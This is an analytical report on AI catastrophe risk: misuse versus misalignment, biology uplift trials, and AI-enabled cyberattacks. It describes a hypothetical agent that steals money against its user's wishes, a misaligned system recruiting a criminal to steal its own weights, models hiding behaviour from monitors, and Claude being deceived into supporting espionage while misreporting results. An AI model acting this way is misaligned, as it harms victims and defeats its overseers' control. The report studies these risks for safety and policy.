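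Ngo prefers the term "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. Humans or AI systems might be in charge, or nobody might know which, but he thinks this usually does not matter for technical work or policy. He pays more attention to the coalition's size. People who fear small coalitions worry that AI will become too widely available, while people who fear large ones worry that it will become too centralised.

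Ngo's idea of a misaligned coalition works well for the president who orders an AI system to arrest his rivals and then loses control of it. Bensinger, who thinks losing control is the main danger, has to know how the coup ends before he can classify it, while Ngo can call the president and the system a misaligned coalition from the first arrest. But the idea doesn't cover harm without a bid for power, such as when someone spreads a disease out of hatred or a grid controller miscalculates in a heatwave. "Illegitimate" is also hard to apply to a government that can change the law before it acts.

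### The agent that robbed a bank

Suppose a user tells an agent to make money by any means, and it breaks into a bank's computers and transfers a million dollars to an outside account. Each row of the table gives a different explanation for these same actions.

| Explanation | Label | Remedy for this case |
|---|---|---|
| The user wanted a theft and worded the order vaguely to be able to deny it | Misuse | Ban and prosecute the user |
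| The user suspected the agent might steal and did not care | Disputed, because the user was reckless | Penalties for recklessness |
| The user wanted lawful trading, and the agent knew this but stole anyway | Misalignment, a form of accident | Retrain the model |
| The user wanted lawful trading, and the agent mistook the bank for a security exercise | Accident without misalignment | Better testing |
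| The user wanted lawful trading, but an outsider hijacked the agent | Misuse by the outsider | Protect agents against hijacking |
| The user disliked the risk of theft, but every competitor took it and cautious firms were closing | Structural risk, as well as recklessness | Rules for the whole industry |

The bank cannot see any of these differences while the theft is happening. In every version, it has to detect an intruder, block the transfers and restore its accounts, and the company that runs the agent has to notice the attack and stop it. Limiting the agent to placing trades through an approved broker would have prevented the theft in all six versions, although a determined thief might then have looked for a less restricted agent.

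The motive can affect an emergency response once the first attack is over. If the user wanted the theft, the company might only need to close one account. If the agent acted against the user's wishes, every other customer's copy might do the same, and the company might have to withdraw the model.

### Releasing an AI to do harm

Someone might order a powerful AI system to do as much harm as possible and leave no way to recall it. This is both misuse and a loss of control, because the person wants the harm but cannot steer the system afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses such a release as a loss of control and argues that one person with a capable agent without safeguards would be enough to cause it.

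The closest precedent, ChaosGPT, was harmless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says this was because it couldn't make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. That was in 2023, and its harmlessness is less reassuring now that agents can break into companies' systems. The paper also argues that releasing a more advanced system could cause mass destruction even if nobody told it to harm people. Some people might release such a system without hating anyone. The paper attributes to Google's co-founder Larry Page the view that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs. Holding that view is very different from releasing a dangerous system, but someone who acted on it might not regard the result as harm.

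Such a release needs less control over AI than a dictatorship does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match a person's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which the system's goals change with the person's. A dictator needs dynamic alignment because he will give new orders for years. Someone who just wants destruction needs the system to share that goal only until it is too late to stop it.

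Defences against misuse, such as identity checks and protection against theft of the model, can work only before someone sets the system loose. Training the model to refuse harmful orders also helps, if that person cannot undo the training. Once the system is loose, defenders face much the same problem as with a misaligned one, except that finding the person who released it might reveal what it is trying to do.

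### Why keep the distinction?

Bensinger defends the distinction as "very natural", because developers either intended a terrible outcome or did not. Another reader of Krueger's post compared AI with guns. Better safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, but preventing school shootings takes laws and security, and preventing deaths in war takes better international relations.

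The same reasoning shaped Google DeepMind's safety plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system is, because the remedies differ. It proposes to counter misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from malicious people, for example by vetting users, and to counter misalignment by supervising training well enough to produce a model that does not pursue harmful goals.

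Some remedies work against each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they make models more helpful and easier to direct. They cite Anthropic researchers who acknowledged that their own training method also made harmful systems easier to build. Research that returns control of a misaligned coalition from AI systems to humans could prevent human extinction but also make a dictatorship easier to establish, so anyone assessing it has to count the two effects separately. This is a serious problem for Ngo's proposal, because such research looks almost pointless if it hardly matters whether humans or AI systems run the coalition.

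The conflict is not inevitable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a system aligned with the interests of everyone it could harm would not serve one group against the rest. However, its owner could use the same techniques to realign it.

The categories can be kept even if some cases don't fit neatly into one. Shah and colleagues say theirs are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. They would generally combine the remedies for misuse and misalignment in such a case. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also accept that different routes to catastrophe can interact, but argue against merging them because they may have different causes or need different safeguards.

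The DeepMind plan also offers some support for the structural objection. Allan Dafoe, who wrote the 2019 critique with Zwetsloot, co-wrote the plan, which includes structural risks as a separate category. It sets them aside because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily create. This is reasonable in a company's technical plan, but if governments divided their work the same way, nobody would be responsible for the arms race.

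### Which decisions depend on the label

Courts deciding who should pay or go to prison need to know what people intended. They also need finer categories than misuse and accident, and many legal systems already distinguish intention, recklessness and negligence. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent that does not understand the consequences of its actions may exceed its implied authority, the powers its user grants without spelling them out. A user who tells an agent to reach a goal "by any means" makes those powers harder to define, though people who say this to a human employee rarely mean to authorize crimes such as burglary.

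The distinction also matters for rules about access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies that provide the underlying models can do far more to prevent misuse than businesses that deploy agents, partly because the providers decide who can use new capabilities. Vetting customers makes sense if the danger comes from malicious outsiders. It does little if honest customers are using a misaligned model, and nothing if the person misusing the model runs the company. Ngo's example of biological weapons suggests that access rules therefore need to specify which actors they are meant to stop.

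Monitoring depends much less on whether a harm is labelled misuse or accident. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that societies need information about how people use agents, both to understand malicious use and to judge whether they rely on agents too heavily. Shah and colleagues include monitoring and access controls in their plans for both misuse and misalignment, and treat a possibly misaligned model like an employee who might betray the company. The methods differ because a model that learns what its monitors look for may hide its behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore warn against using a monitor's findings to train the model.

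Containment should not wait for a decision about whether an incident was misuse or an accident. To stop an agent that is spreading through a network, engineers need to cut its connections, revoke its passwords and shut down its copies, whoever started it. If they also preserve its instructions and a record of its actions, investigators can work out later what the user wanted.

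## Can AI give untrained people a biological or chemical weapon?

The fear of small groups depends on the claim that AI can supply the skills they lack. Researchers can test this by comparing beginners given an AI model with beginners given only the internet. Such studies have found large gains on computer-based tasks but small and uncertain gains in the laboratory. Most of the studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

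### Why one failure is enough

A would-be attacker has to plan a weapon, obtain materials, produce it and use it, all without alerting the police. Each stage contains smaller steps, and failure at any of them can make the rest useless. Suppose there are seven steps and a person has a 50 per cent chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. If AI raises the chance at three steps to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to 4.6 per cent, about six times as high. The table varies the numbers in this invented example.

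| Case | Chance of completing all seven steps |
|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 0.8% |
| Three steps raised to 90% | 4.6% |
| Every step raised to 71% | 9.1% |
| Three steps raised to 90%, but one of the others only 1% | 0.09% |
| 50% at every step, with three tries at each | 39% |

A little AI help with every step of making a weapon can raise an untrained person's chance of success more than a lot of help with a few steps. If AI cannot help with one very hard step, the overall chance stays tiny. Repeated attempts raise it the most, but they require time, materials and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong.

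The assumption of independent steps leaves out that one person or small team attempts all of them, and that careful, persistent people tend to do well throughout. If one person in ten had a 90 per cent chance at every step and everyone else had about 46 per cent, the average would still be 50 per cent, but about 5 per cent of people would complete every step instead of 0.8 per cent. It therefore matters whether AI helps people already close to succeeding or those who would fail anyway.

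### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial. LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

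Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The virus was a safer stand-in that cannot replicate by itself. Staff who did not know which participants had used AI judged the results. The table gives the success rates for each task, as published by Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial.

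| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it finished all three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce.

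The rates also show that treating the tasks as independent can be badly wrong. Multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks gives 1.2 per cent, but 6.6 per cent of the group finished all three. This is partly because nobody could attempt the virus task before succeeding with the cells. Even after allowing for that, about three times as many people finished all three as would be expected if the tasks were independent, presumably because the same capable people did well at several tasks.

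Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore cannot rule out a large relative gain from AI.

The trial is more informative about the absolute gain. The group with AI did 1.4 percentage points worse, with a 95 per cent interval from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, describes a high-risk scenario that requires a gain of 10 points among science and engineering graduates. Mid-2025 models probably fell short of that, at least for beginners with eight weeks to work.

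AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The group using it reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps more often and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

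In the invented example, a gain of that size at each of the seven steps would raise the chance of success at each step from 50 per cent to 71 per cent, and the chance of completing the chain more than elevenfold. The trial gives no sign of such compounding, since the same analysis estimated only a 1.32-fold gain for the three core tasks together. That estimate is also very uncertain.

The organisers made success easier than it would be in a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, splitting the work into separate tasks and simplifying some of them. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study outside the sessions, while a determined person could spend much longer learning to get good answers from it.

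An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States also found a small gain that chance could explain. Researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to modify bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. With so few participants, the pilot could reliably detect only an enormous effect, so it adds little to the evidence from the larger trial.

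### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) studied the trial participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found a cause of the beginners' failure besides the lack of tacit knowledge that the trial seemed to show. They worked with a team from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute.

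The DNA task began with a step that participants could do entirely on a computer, which was to choose the right pieces from a collection of 17 and the right method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

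If all 60 had begun with a correct plan and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a correct plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Seventeen people failed even with a correct plan, so good advice would not have removed the practical difficulty.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the 2025 trial, and respond better to badly worded questions. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about current models. However, a model that gives beginners a correct plan would still have to help them carry it out, and a review of old conversations cannot show how often it would succeed.

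### Why written tests give a different answer

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus research, and candidates must pick every correct statement from a list. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. This result worried many people because the questions cover troubleshooting as well as textbook facts.

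Beginners also do much better on such tests with AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied two groups on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience typically completed one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

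In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent with AI, a large increase of roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are ratios of odds, not of accuracy.

On the virology test, novices with AI averaged 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for novices without it and 22 per cent for experts without it. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so extra time may explain part of the novices' lead.

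AI gave no advantage on one virus design task, for which participants already had the key scientific paper. Those without AI scored 58 per cent and those with it scored 53 per cent. AI may therefore help partly by finding the right source, although the researchers made errors in setting up this task that make the result less reliable.

About 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no indication that safeguards had hindered them. The participants were answering test questions, not asking for help with an actual attack, so this result does not show that safeguards would fail against an attacker.

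Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found a larger gap in medical advice. Models working alone identified the patient's condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people without the models.

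People can miss much of a model's knowledge when they talk to it, because they have to know what to ask and when to doubt an answer. Experts usually write the questions used to test models, so those questions already contain the right technical terms. A beginner looking at a cloudy flask may not know whether the cloudiness matters or how to describe it. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with AI never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

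Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping. The people without AI became more convinced that models would have helped them, which is similar to what outsiders believe when they see only the test scores.

### What newer models can do

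Models have improved a great deal since the 2025 trial. There seem to be no public results yet from a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the evidence on them consists of planning exercises and tests of the models themselves.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of Beam, the company's new model, and others used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. Experts scored the plans on 14 aspects that a workable plan should cover, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The difference between the groups' scores was not statistically significant. One participant earned about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's combined score, so one capable person could have decided the comparison.

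A comparison with Kimi K3 is also narrower than a comparison with the internet, because it tests only whether releasing Beam would increase the existing risk. If both models gave beginners substantial help, the trial might show no difference between them. Reflection says its own laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, are at an early stage.

Recent tests of models resemble daily laboratory work more closely than older exams did. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. It notes that earlier tests used charts and images chosen for scientific papers, so they may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous pictures that researchers usually face.

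In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge, so an experienced user who can supply such a hint may get much more from the same model than a beginner.

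These tasks involve research questions that nobody has answered yet. Following a known method may require fewer such decisions, and a model that scores 41 per cent on these tasks would not necessarily mislead a beginner 59 per cent of the time.

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. Active Site mentions chemical synthesis only as a skill that future trials could test. Aum Shinrikyo's experience suggests that trained chemists can succeed where a biological programme fails, but that is not evidence about beginners using AI. A chemical does not spread from person to person, so an attacker would need much more of it than of a contagious pathogen to kill a million people. Better chemical advice from AI could therefore make smaller attacks more common without making a catastrophe much more likely.

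### People who already have training

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. People with some training may also need help with fewer of the steps in making a weapon.

Tests of written plans offer some evidence that AI helps. In a 2024 study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, OpenAI gave some participants GPT-4 and compared them with others who had only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, AI added 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic later found a clearer difference in a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 people. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with AI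 and 0.37 without it, but even their best plans were not fully workable.

A trained person may be better than a beginner at repairing a flawed plan, so written scores could understate the danger from trained people. But many of them could find the same information without AI, given enough time. A laboratory trial would help separate these possibilities, although none with trained participants appears to be public. METR argues that researchers should begin designing such trials now. They will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success in new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

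The 2025 trial found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but all its participants were close to being beginners, so it provides little evidence about how much AI helps more experienced people.

### Specialised design tools

Chatbots mostly help people understand and apply existing biology. Biological design tools are specialised models that learn from genetic or protein data and propose new sequences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes. Sixteen of the genomes produced viruses that infected and killed bacteria.

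The result shows that AI can help design a working virus, though these viruses were simple ones that attack bacteria. Experienced scientists carried out the project, so it is not evidence that AI can help untrained people. For now, design tools are more likely to expand what experts can make than to increase the number of people who can make anything.

General-purpose agents could change this by operating the specialised tools for people who do not understand them. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) made an initial assessment of this possibility for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and called for targeted testing of agents' design abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have already outperformed the median expert on tasks such as designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work.

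Controlling access to computing power may also be less effective at containing design tools than at containing chatbots. According to Hindustan Times, a relatively small model trained on suitable biological data can design new viruses that infect bacteria. A smaller model is easier to copy and run, although its size doesn't make its designs easy to build.

### What developers' declarations mean

AI companies set thresholds of biological and chemical capability at which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined "High" capability as giving people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It reserved "Critical" for greater abilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

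In July 2025 OpenAI began to treat ChatGPT agent as having High capability. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had given a similar reason for its protections on Claude Opus 4.

These declarations therefore mean that a company could not rule out an increase in danger, not that anyone had measured one. Participants in the 2025 laboratory trial could use Claude Opus 4, among other models, and showed no clear overall gain. That result does not make the precaution a mistake, because Anthropic had to decide before the trial, and its threshold also covers people with more training than most participants had.

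### What forecasters make of the evidence

In another 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, asked experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a team of leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert expected AI to do this only after 2030, but later testing found that o3 already had.

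In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study for the same institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the 2025 trial. Before seeing the results, the median respondent predicted that 12 per cent of participants would finish the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists predicted 30 and 40 per cent. The strong forecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 per cent, but they also overestimated how much AI would help.

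Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. An annual risk of 0.2 per cent would amount to about 2 per cent over ten years. The estimate includes accidental releases from laboratories, so the same forecasters would give a lower figure for deliberate attacks alone.

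If a future laboratory trial found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The forecast risk would thus roughly double for a fivefold increase in the success rate. This is plausible if the other obstacles remain and many outbreaks have nothing to do with beginners using AI.

The exact numbers in both surveys are uncertain because forecasters have almost no comparable events to learn from. In the second survey, the middle half of the first answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The forecasts are more useful for showing which evidence changes people's minds. In 2025 a high AI score on a written test would have raised the experts' estimate fivefold, but a laboratory trial in which AI users did no better than others led many respondents to lower theirs.

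### The trial that would settle most of the question

Researchers could repeat the 2025 trial with current models and more participants. If 5 per cent of people succeeded with the internet and 15 per cent with AI, a trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twice as many as in 2025. Participants should also have time to learn to use AI well, and access to both agents and chatbots. A third group with university laboratory training would show whether AI helps people more when they already have some skill.

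If AI raised beginners' success rate by 10 percentage points or more on a hard enough task, that would meet the condition in Righetti's high-risk scenario and be strong evidence for the most disputed step in the argument about small groups. If several generations of better models raised it by only a point or two, that argument would be much weaker for beginners, though not for trained people. Parry and colleagues' median respondent expected 7 per cent of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 per cent in 2030.

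Even a large gain would apply to only some of the steps in an attack. The 2025 trial did not test whether people could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid attention, and researchers cannot safely test the later steps.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with the estimated cost of leading biology tests. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than the shortage of time and experienced staff, especially now that governments fund organizations such as the United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. METR proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between.

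## Does AI favour cyberattackers, and how much harm could they do?

The practical difficulties that stopped beginners in the laboratory matter much less in a computer network, where an AI agent can do the work itself. By December 2026, agents could break into well-protected test networks without human help, and attackers were using AI against banks and governments. Yet no known cyberattack has come close to causing $100 billion in damage or a million deaths. The danger depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how much damage an attack could do if the defenders failed.

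### Finding a flaw is faster than repairing it

The offence-defence balance of a technology is whether it helps attackers or defenders more, for the same effort and cost. In cybersecurity, both sides begin by searching software for flaws. Defenders have the advantages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as fuller access to their own systems. But an attacker can use a flaw immediately, whereas a defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and get every owner to install it. Attackers can also learn from the published fix where the flaw was.

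Computer owners can be very slow to install security fixes. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had issued a fix for three months earlier.

The invented numbers below show how AI could change the time during which attackers can use a flaw.

| Case | Attackers can use the flaw after | Owner installs the repair after | Time exposed |
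|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 days | 40 days | 10 days |
| Both sides twice as fast | 15 days | 20 days | 5 days |
| Attackers ten times as fast, owner twice as fast | 3 days | 20 days | 17 days |
| Attackers ten times as fast, owner repairs within a day | 3 days | 1 day | None |
| Attackers ten times as fast, equipment that nobody can repair | 3 days | Never | No limit |

Defenders gain if AI speeds up both sides equally, but they lose if attackers speed up while system owners still need weeks to test and install security fixes. Fixes are slow to reach much of the equipment in power stations, waterworks and hospitals, which often outlives the manufacturer's support and is hard to switch off for maintenance.

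On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They accept that AI will improve defence over time, but say it is already shortening the interval between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They expect AI to transform both attack and defence within months, and they call unsupported old systems "strategic liabilities". The warning contains no measurements, so evidence for its urgency has to come from other sources.

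### Tests of AI as an attacker

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on separate hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete at this success rate was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

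Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The collection has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so these tasks can no longer measure the upper limit of the model's abilities.

Real attacks link many such tasks together. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full takeover has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten, though the improvement could be luck. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes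 Cooling Tower as a simulation of an industrial control system. In both simulations, the attacker began with access to the network, and nobody was defending it.

AISI's next simulation, Zero Energy, has much stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78 per cent.

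The conditions favoured the attacker, though. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one Windows security feature, no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. One reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, is that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

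The price may matter as much as the success rate. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, an attacker could try a thousand companies for about $168,000 and might profit even if nearly all attempts failed.

Three months before AISI published the Zero Energy result, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

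OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as High for biology as a precaution, but this time it says it believes the model has the ability. Two kinds of software are fewer than the "many" systems in the first condition, but Zero Energy provides independent evidence for the second condition.

Astra also has clear limits. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test it on 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but left more than 60 per cent unsolved.

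### What defenders gain from the same models

None of these tests measures the offence-defence balance, because they leave out what a defender with the same model could do. Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to protect important software. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the company considers Mythos too powerful for general release. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

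Defenders can use AI to find flaws. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, some of them in major operating systems and browsers. More than 99 per cent had not been repaired at the time, which is what one would expect if repair were the bottleneck. But the figure dates from around the model's announcement in April 2026, when software maintainers had had little time to respond. The share still unrepaired a year later would be much better evidence of whether repair is the bottleneck.

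Repair can be quick when the people who find a problem also control the system. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search a test version of their own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems, though few town councils have a team that could do the same.

Early access also helps only while attackers lack comparable models, and Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, is building an AI-powered national defence system that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Some measures are faster, such as the 90-day campaign the FBI began on 30 November 2026 to help American companies and public bodies protect themselves. The campaign involves all 55 FBI field offices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift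 to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*.

### Attacks that people have ordered

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese government. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases, according to Monte Caseros Total's *China está vinculada a "ataques" de piratería impulsados por inteligencia artificial*. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after persuading it that they worked for a legitimate security company.

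Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. If people do a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and people had to check them.

The next widely reported case did not require a government's backing. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, said an unidentified hacker used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and January 2026. The data reportedly included tax and voter records, although some agencies said they had found no sign of a break-in.

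By late 2026 attackers could use ready-made software to direct the AI. ARTEX is an open-source program that connects to outside models and uses them to test a network's security with little human input. Its developer withdrew it in October because of widespread abuse, but copies still circulate. The FBI said in a notice of 13 November that attackers had used it since at least August and had sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. They mostly ran it on Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek (Infosecurity Magazine, *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*), so they did not need a model as strong as Astra.

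Most of the targets in the known ARTEX campaigns seem to have avoided a break-in. One group tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments through a compromised backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this number refers to attempted sign-ins, though early reports could give the impression that the group had entered every environment. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports at least 162 confirmed break-ins, about 7 per cent of the attempts. It also reports that a Chinese espionage group attacked more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine.

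Attackers can do a lot of harm even with a low success rate if each attempt takes little effort. The FBI found ARTEX particularly good at spotting systems that owners overlook, such as old services and supplier portals. Even if a company repairs 99 of its 100 systems, an automated search may find the one it missed. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks, mostly carried out with ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations. The group stole about 8.2 million records.

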